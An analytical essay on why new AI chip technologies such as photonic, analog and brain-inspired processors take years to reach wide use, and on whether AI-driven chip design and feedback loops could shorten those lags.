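A photonic processor can multiply two numbers by setting the brightness of a light beam in proportion to the first number and passing the beam through a component that lets through a fraction proportional to the second. A detector that collects many such beams adds up the results. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, so engineers have long hoped to run them this way with less energy. However, a digital circuit only has to distinguish a one from a zero, while a photonic circuit has to measure brightness accurately, and the energy needed for that measurement rises exponentially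 with its precision.

Lightmatter announced a photonic AI processor in August 2020, according to insideHPC's *Lightmatter Introduces Optical Processor to Speed Compute for Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Almost five years later, *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) described a processor that ran real neural networks, including ResNet (which classifies images), BERT (which processes text) and a program that plays Atari games. According to Lightmatter's post *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor ran them without modification and came close to the accuracy of an ordinary 32-bit computer.

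The machine has six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. To improve precision, the engineers gave each block of numbers a shared scale, set by the largest number in the block, and amplified the signal before measuring it. The photonic components are also sensitive to temperature, so electronic circuits have to keep all of them stable.

As a demonstration of accuracy, this was impressive. It was less impressive as a demonstration of efficiency, which is the main reason to compute with light. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light:

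65.5 ÷ 79.6 = 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt

Nvidia's GB200 rack, which was already on sale, delivers about 4.2 trillion 16-bit operations per watt of GPU power, or half as many without a shortcut that skips zeros. The photonic processor was two and a half to five times less efficient than this product, which it would have to replace, though the comparison is rough because the number formats differ. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, describes the raw performance of this processor more favorably, along with that of a Lightelligence processor whose results appeared in *Nature* at the same time.

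The models were also small. BERT, from 2018, has a few hundred million parameters, while the largest models now have a trillion or more. The processor has to fetch those parameters from memory, and Lightmatter acknowledges that moving data takes at least as much energy and time as computing. If computing takes half the energy, a processor that used no energy to compute would only halve the total. A slow connection limited Intel's Optane drives in much the same way.

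Lightmatter has given no date for selling the processor. In a foreword to its post, the company describes the work as a look ahead and commits to optical links instead. This makes business sense because customers can add a better link to the chips they already buy. Ho, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, now runs OpenAI's hardware program, and the chip he built there is electronic.

### A promised photonic server

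Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, raised $110 million in January 2026 from investors including Microsoft's venture fund. According to *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026), the company planned to let customers evaluate hardware that year, then sell its first commercial systems and increase production in 2028.

The company's main idea is to make the light-controlling components about 10,000 times smaller by using a metamaterial, a surface whose fine structure determines what it does to light. Many more of them would then fit on a chip. As xpu.pub explains in *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026), earlier photonic chips multiplied numbers in grids of perhaps 64 by 64, which is too small to gain much over electronics. Neurophos promises 1,024 by 1,024, or 256 times as many cells, running at 56 billion cycles a second.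 If each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, a grid performs

2 × 1,024² × 56 billion = 117,000 trillion operations a second

Neurophos advertises 2 million trillion for a server with eight modules. One grid per module would give less than half of that, so either each module has at least two grids or the company is counting more generously.

On paper, the server would be about 24 times as efficient as the GPUs in a GB200 rack with 4-bit numbers, but it would be poor at anything more precise. By xpu.pub's figures, it would run at less than 1% of the rack's speed with 16-bit numbers, making it unsuitable for most training. There is still a large market for running finished models in 4 bits.

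Much of the evidence is missing. Neurophos has shown computer renderings of the server but has not explained how the modules would work together, and it has withheld details of its metamaterial. It also needs software that lets customers run their existing models, which many electronic competitors have failed to produce. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin racks do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as GB200 racks. If the same ratio applies to the raw figures, Neurophos's 24-fold lead has already shrunk to less than fivefold, more than a year before the promised first sale.

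Neurophos looks unlikely to deliver in 2028. It would have to go from a proof of concept to commercial production faster than the industry did with co-packaged optics, which does much less and replaces a simpler product. Neurophos says its design uses only standard materials from silicon fabs. If that is correct, it has the advantage of not needing a new factory.

### Analog and brain-inspired chips

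Another way to avoid moving data is to compute inside the memory. In an analog in-memory chip, each memory cell stores a number as its conductance, meaning how easily it lets current through. If the chip applies a voltage to each cell and connects the cells to a shared wire, the physics does the arithmetic:

total current = (voltage 1 × conductance 1) + (voltage 2 × conductance 2) + ...

IBM demonstrated a chip with 35 million such cells in 2023 and used it for speech recognition. The cells drift over time and no two are identical, so these chips have the same trouble with precision as photonic chips.

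Brain-inspired chips use artificial neurons that send brief pulses only when there is something to signal, which saves power when there is little activity. IBM presented TrueNorth in 2014 and Intel presented Loihi in 2017, but both remained research chips. Today's large language models use nearly all of a chip nearly all of the time, so they would gain little from this power saving. Lightmatter, a competitor, argues that analog and brain-inspired chips often can't run existing algorithms. The criticism is fair, because an AI company would have to change its models as well as its hardware.

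We can't estimate a typical lag for new computing principles from these cases, because none has reached mass production and some probably never will.

### From first sale to wide use

A chip that is on sale can still be a tiny part of the world's computing power. Suppose the total installed power grows by a factor g every year, and a new chip makes up a share s of everything added. If the total starts at 1, it reaches gᵗ after t years, so companies have added gᵗ − 1, and s(gᵗ − 1) of this is the new chip. Dividing by the total gives

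new chip's share of installed power = s × (1 − g⁻ᵗ)

if nobody retires old chips. With threefold growth and half of all additions, the share after one year is 0.5 × (1 − 1/3), or one third.

It is possible to make a rough estimate of current growth from sales. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, 2.1 times what it was a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years implies that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. The new computing power that customers buy is therefore growing by a factor of

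2.1 × 1.5 = about 3.2 a year

and if this continues, the installed total will grow at about the same rate. Nvidia is only one supplier, though by far the largest, and its revenue includes network equipment.

Shilov reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that Rubin systems earned nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, about 19% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. That is a realistic share of hardware additions for a new product.

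| Share of additions | Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 33% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 3.2-fold | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| 19% | 3.2-fold | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.5-fold | 17% | 28% | 35% |

The third row is too pessimistic for Rubin, because Rubin's share of sales will rise as Nvidia stops making older products, and each dollar spent on it buys more computing power. But the row still shows that a product's share of installed power can never exceed its share of additions. A start-up that wins 5% of new orders will still have less than 5% of installed power after ten years.

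Fast growth also shortens the time a chip stays important. If the chip in the first row went out of production after one year, its share would fall from 33% to 11% in the following year, even if every unit stayed in use. A new AI chip can therefore become important within a year of its first sale and marginal two years later, which never happened with the car or the telephone.

Amazon installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 190,000 a month, while Nvidia makes about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month for all its customers. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2029 (HackerNoon, *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*). The only large project for OpenAI's Jalapeño chips with a reported size is about 300 megawatts, or 3% of the planned 10 gigawatts, and was still under negotiation in December 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI eyes SB Energy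 data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*).

### Shortages in late 2026

Even a chip with plenty of buyers needs parts, a data center and electricity before it can be used. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency lists chip packaging, memory, power equipment and grid connections as constraints on data centers. It projects that data centers' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an increase equivalent to about 57 gigawatts of constant demand. AI accounts for roughly three quarters of that increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect companies to build all of them.

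The shortages of memory and packaging favor large buyers. By November 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, more than three times its quarterly revenue, and most of the latest increase was for memory. It has also signed agreements with two manufacturers to expand production of substrates, the small boards at the base of a chip package. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, so OpenAI has to compete with Nvidia for it. A start-up without a memory contract could finish designing a better processor on time and still be unable to ship it.

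Suppliers can relieve some of these shortages within a year or two by adding machines to existing factories. Electricity shortages take longer to relieve because new power lines need permits and construction. Nvidia plans to sell seven-rack units that arrive wired and tested, which it expects to cut installation from about six months to 14 days. The first factory is supposed to make up to 70 units, or 490 racks, a month, about half of Nvidia's current output. But the 14 days begin only when the units reach a site that already has power and cooling, so faster installation doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

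A shortage of electricity has two opposing effects on a new chip's share of the installed total. It slows the growth of that total, so old chips keep a larger share for longer. It also makes buyers care more about work done per watt, so an efficient new chip gets more of the orders. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year but the chip took 80% of additions, its share after one year would be 27%, not far below the 33% in the original example. Owners who can't get more power might also remove old chips to make room for new ones, which would raise the new chip's share further, but the formula doesn't include removals.

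## Whether AI could shorten the lag

AI is likely to shorten the lag for new chip designs by months, because much of the design work already happens on computers. To shorten the lag for new transistors, materials and lithography machines by years, it would also have to speed up building and testing. The case for very fast progress therefore relies heavily on new designs that existing factories can make.

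### The feedback-loop argument

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider what happens if AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI, which then designs better chips. Their wider case that this could happen quickly has five premises:

1. AI can take over the thinking in chip research, including the work that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.
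2. Much of the progress in chips needs no new factory.
3. Fabs can adopt a new technology within months, and then print chips with it over many more months.
4. The parts of the industry that change slowly, such as lithography machines and basic materials, drive less of the progress.
5. AI will shorten the delays that remain.

Whether progress speeds up depends on a number they call r. If the total research done so far doubles, the output of that research grows by a factor of

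2^r

If r is exactly 1, output doubles too, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate, because the next doubling of research takes twice as much work but there is twice as much AI to do it. If r is above 1, the supply of AI labor grows faster than the work required, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
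|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | About 1, possibly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots and new factories | Above 1 | 80% |

The chance is 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

Davidson and colleagues start their estimate for chip technology with a historical r of about 5. They assume that human thinking accounts for 60% of the research input, which reduces r to 3. They double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then cut it to about 4 because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. They reduce it further, by an unspecified amount, for physical limits. Each step is a judgment call, and Davidson and colleagues describe the work as a rough research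 note. Still, an r of 4 could fall by two-thirds and remain above 1.

The percentages apply only if AI already does all the research and if regulation and other human constraints don't slow it down. The number r measures how much progress a given amount of research produces, not how many years pass before the result reaches a data center, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance that the lag gets shorter.

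### How long one trip round the loop takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that models of this process have neglected how long each trip round the loop takes. Suppose each trip doubles the performance of the chips. Performance then rises 1,024-fold in ten years if a trip takes one year, but only about tenfold if it takes three. In a mathematical model, growth can reach infinity only if the trips quickly shrink towards zero length, which is hard to imagine while a wafer spends months in a fab.

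Davidson had put a number on part of this delay in an earlier model of AI progress, which he presented in draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His best guess was one year between a chip's design and its commercial release. The cautious value was 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a fab, and the most optimistic was zero, for designs that existing production lines can print. Davidson has explained that the one-year figure averages over improvements that need a new fab and improvements that don't. If the first kind takes 2.5 years and the second takes no time, an average of one year means that 40% of improvements need a fab:

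40% × 2.5 + 60% × 0 = 1 year

Zero is too low even for a design that needs no new factory. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about a year to get from tape-out to a data center. With one year for such designs, the average rises to

40% × 2.5 + 60% × 1 = 1.6 years

This is still a short delay, but it begins when the design is finished, so it excludes the years of research that a new process generation needs first. Davidson also accepts that a new chip takes months or years after its release to make up a significant fraction of the world's computing power, and that longer delays would make software relatively more important.

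### How much progress needs a new factory

Recent history supports the claim that chips can improve a lot without new factories. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for the performance per dollar of AI chips is much shorter than transistor density alone could explain. If density rises by 15% every two years, its share of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) is

(ln 1.15 ÷ 2) ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 1.7) = 17%

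or about a sixth. This understates the contribution of new processes, which also reduce the power each transistor uses. But much of the rest must have come from other sources, such as better designs, packaging and memory.

It takes years to get the process for a new kind of transistor working and the machines in place. The claim that fabs adopt new technology within months is true only of the final increase in output after that.

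Lithography is the clearest exception to the fast timetable. In an online discussion of the argument, a commenter suggested that improvements to ASML's machines presumably take longer than months because they often require new fabs, and Davidson agreed. He had earlier agreed that very rapid progress might require new factories for the machine makers as well as the chipmakers.

This concession only slightly weakens a forecast for the next few years. ASML expects to take about four years to bring its 1,000-watt light source from demonstration to mass production. At the current rate, the performance per dollar of AI chips will grow about fivefold in that time. Over a longer period the slow parts matter more, because designers can't repeat some of their best improvements indefinitely. For example, AI chips have gained a great deal by using shorter numbers, going from 16 bits to 8 and then 4,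 but two more halvings would leave only one bit.

### What AI has done for chip design

The makers of chip design software report their largest gains from AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, before the layout stage. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, which language models are good at writing, and a simulation quickly shows whether the code passes or fails.

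| Company | Task | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | One round of verification, in use at Nvidia | Five weeks to less than a day |
| Synopsys | Specification to verified code, normally four to six months for a team | Twice as fast, up to five times in some cases |
| Synopsys | Finding and fixing errors | 25% to 40% |
| Fujitsu, using Synopsys software | Writing the code | 10% to 30% more productive |
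| Empyrean | One layout task | Four weeks to one |

All these figures come from the software companies or their customers, and they use different baselines. The largest gains are for the narrowest tasks. Doubling the speed of a four- to six-month job saves two to three months, which is 10% to 15% of the 20 months that Jalapeño took. Another software company, ChipAgents, reports that its agents cut each round of one customer's search for the cause of a fault from days to 15 to 60 minutes, and estimates that this saved the project one to two weeks.

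Layout is harder to speed up because it involves many trade-offs, and because some of the programs take days or weeks to run no matter how quickly an AI agent makes decisions. Empyrean's figure suggests that AI can help with particular layout tasks, and the start-up Cognichip claims to cut design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Synopsys planned to put its agents on general sale by the end of 2026, but people will still approve the important steps, as Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports.

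An AI agent has already taken a simple processor from a 219-word specification to a layout in 12 hours. In *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, Kundu compares its performance to that of a cheap laptop chip from 2011, though the processor had run only in simulation. If a fab then took three months to make the chip, design would account for about half a percent of the total time, so even a perfect design agent could hardly shorten the project further.

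AI might save more time by preventing design errors that force a second round of manufacturing. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents who work on chips of this kind said their first version had succeeded, compared with 14.4% in 2024. The rate fell while AI was becoming common in this work. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants were using AI beyond trials, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly.

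These surveys don't show that AI made designs worse. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* (2026) reports that the study's lead researcher warned against blaming a single cause. Only 320 participants came from such projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that risk increasingly comes from interactions between hardware, software, power and other parts of the system, not only from isolated errors. Agents that quickly check one block of code may miss problems in these interactions.

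Suppose an extra round of manufacturing takes five months. If AI reduced the share of projects that need one from 95% to 50%, the average saving would be

(0.95 − 0.50) × 5 = 2.25 months

or about as much as doubling the speed of the work from specification to verified code. Better coordination might save some time as well. WFTV describes a start-up, Tymeline, whose founder says that managers often run chip projects on information one or two weeks old, because they hold reviews that seldom.

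### Ten years with faster thinking

Consider a new kind of transistor that takes ten years to go from laboratory demonstration to mass production. Suppose that four of those years go on thinking and six on building and testing. The split is invented, but the result is similar for any technology with a lot of physical work:

new lag = (years of thinking ÷ speed-up) + years of building and testing

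If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the lag is

4 ÷ 10 + 6 = 6.4 years

Even infinitely fast thinking leaves six.

| Speed-up in thinking | Speed-up in building and testing | Total lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years |
| 10 times | None | 6.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.9 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, doubling the speed of the physical work saves another three years. But the split between thinking and physical work isn't fixed, because better thinking can reduce how much building and testing a project needs.

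Suppose engineers have to find the right setting for one manufacturing step to within one part in 256, and each batch of test wafers takes three months. With one test in each batch, they can halve the range each time, so they need eight batches, or two years. With three tests in each batch, they can divide the range by four each time, so they need four batches, or one year. With 15 tests in each batch, they need only two batches and finish in six months. That schedule uses 30 tests instead of 8, so finishing sooner takes more money and factory capacity.

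AI could also narrow the range of settings before the first batch. If simulations ruled out all but a sixteenth of the range, the engineers in the one-test example would need four batches instead of eight. Engineers already run simulations and try several settings in a batch, so the ten-year lag already reflects some of this saved time. AI could save the most additional time where a good model of the physics exists. A simulation is unlikely to reveal an unknown contaminant, such as the sodium that ruined early metal-oxide transistors, unless someone has thought to include it.

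AI has less room to shorten reliability tests, because engineers already speed them up with heat. At even higher temperatures, a chip may fail in ways it never would in normal use, which would make the results misleading.

### Materials and factories

Materials scientists have a similar complaint about claims that AI will bring a wave of new materials. At a conference covered by Science|Business, researchers said they were good at making tiny amounts of promising materials but had no way to produce them at scale. "Discovery is not the bottleneck," said Ben Reinhardt, the founder of Speculative Technologies, a research organization. If so, AI that proposes thousands of new compounds would mostly add to the number of materials waiting to be scaled up.

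Automated laboratories, in which robots mix and test compounds that software suggests, address part of the lag. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that theirs had made several dozen new compounds in 17 days, though other chemists disputed that they were new. A factory process for making the compounds would still have been a long way off. Researchers could in principle use the same kind of equipment to search for better ways to manufacture a material, which would help more because manufacturing is the stage where materials get stuck.

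Chips need much less material than buildings or aircraft do. A 4-nanometer layer of hafnium oxide across a 30-centimeter wafer weighs less than 3 milligrams, so a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month deposits only about 55 grams of it. Making enough of a material is therefore rarely the difficulty. The layer has to be almost perfectly uniform and last for years inside a working chip, and checking this requires processing and testing wafers.

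Some improvements also need a new fab. The time this takes varies a lot between countries, even for one company:

| TSMC fab | Construction begins | Mass production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (5-nanometer) | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | About 2¼ years |
| Kumamoto, Japan (older processes) | April 2022 | December 2024 | About 2⅔ years |
| Arizona, United States (4-nanometer) | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3⅔ years |

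TSMC knew how to build a fab in all three places, so a lack of knowledge about chips can't explain much of the difference. The company partly blamed a shortage of skilled workers in Arizona. AI could help with planning and permit applications, but replacing missing electricians and pipefitters would take capable robots. Davidson and colleagues include robots in their chip-production loop, where they would have to build factories as well as chips. Building as fast in Arizona as in Taiwan would save about 17 months.

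A company can also save some time by starting to build a fab before the new process is ready, but it then risks owning an expensive building it can't use. If AI made engineers more confident about when a process would work, more companies might take that risk.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Brooks allows decades for a new idea to be developed and adopted. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse these slow stages with publicity, which can grow far faster. Hardware takes even longer to spread than software, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and almost 40 years later the leading American company had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had believed the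 same about every technology in his examples.

That reply is a good warning against wishful thinking, but none of those earlier technologies could do research. Brooks's time scale for hardware also fits AI chips poorly. Nvidia's Rubin systems sold in large numbers almost immediately because they replaced earlier Nvidia systems for customers who already had the software. Brooks also describes a phase after a solid demonstration when major refinements arrive about every six months. His longer estimates apply better to something like a photonic processor, which customers would have to learn to trust and program.

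The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to change the economy because organizations and laws have to adapt. Factory owners, for instance, took 40 years to reorganize their buildings around electric power. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan applies this argument to self-improving AI. He points out that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trial, which can take 10 to 15 years and which laboratory computation can't replace.

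Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the underlying disagreement to how forecasters picture AI advancing. Those who expect sudden change imagine progress inside an isolated laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come through repeated contact with the real world. Chip development falls between the two. It needs physical experiments, but chip companies own the equipment and can run it day and night. They can also use heat to age chips faster, an option doctors don't have with patients. A few very large customers buy most AI chips, so a new design doesn't have to wait for thousands of organizations to change how they work.

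The objection is stronger for manufacturing. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, and that the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. Raising a fab's yield is similar, because engineers can't find many of the defects until they have made a lot of wafers.

### Faster competitors

AI would help both established and new chips, but it might help established ones more, because improving an existing product is largely design work, while a new computing principle needs years of building and testing. A shorter lag therefore doesn't guarantee that more laboratory devices will succeed.

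Take a device with ten times the performance of current chips and a ten-year lag. If current chips double in performance every two years, the device arrives with only 31% of their performance. Now suppose AI cuts the lag to 6.4 years but also halves the doubling time to one year:

10 ÷ 2^6.4 = 12%

AI could bring a new device to market sooner but leave it further behind its competitor, which AI can also improve. The device gains from AI only if its lag shrinks by a larger factor than the competitor's doubling time. If the lag fell to 6.4 years, the competitor's doubling time would have to stay above 1.28 years for the device to gain. It may not fall that far, because the competitor also needs masks, wafers and memory, and AI could improve the new device during development. But a company with a product on sale can use each improvement as soon as a fab can make it, while the new device's developers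 wait for their first factory.
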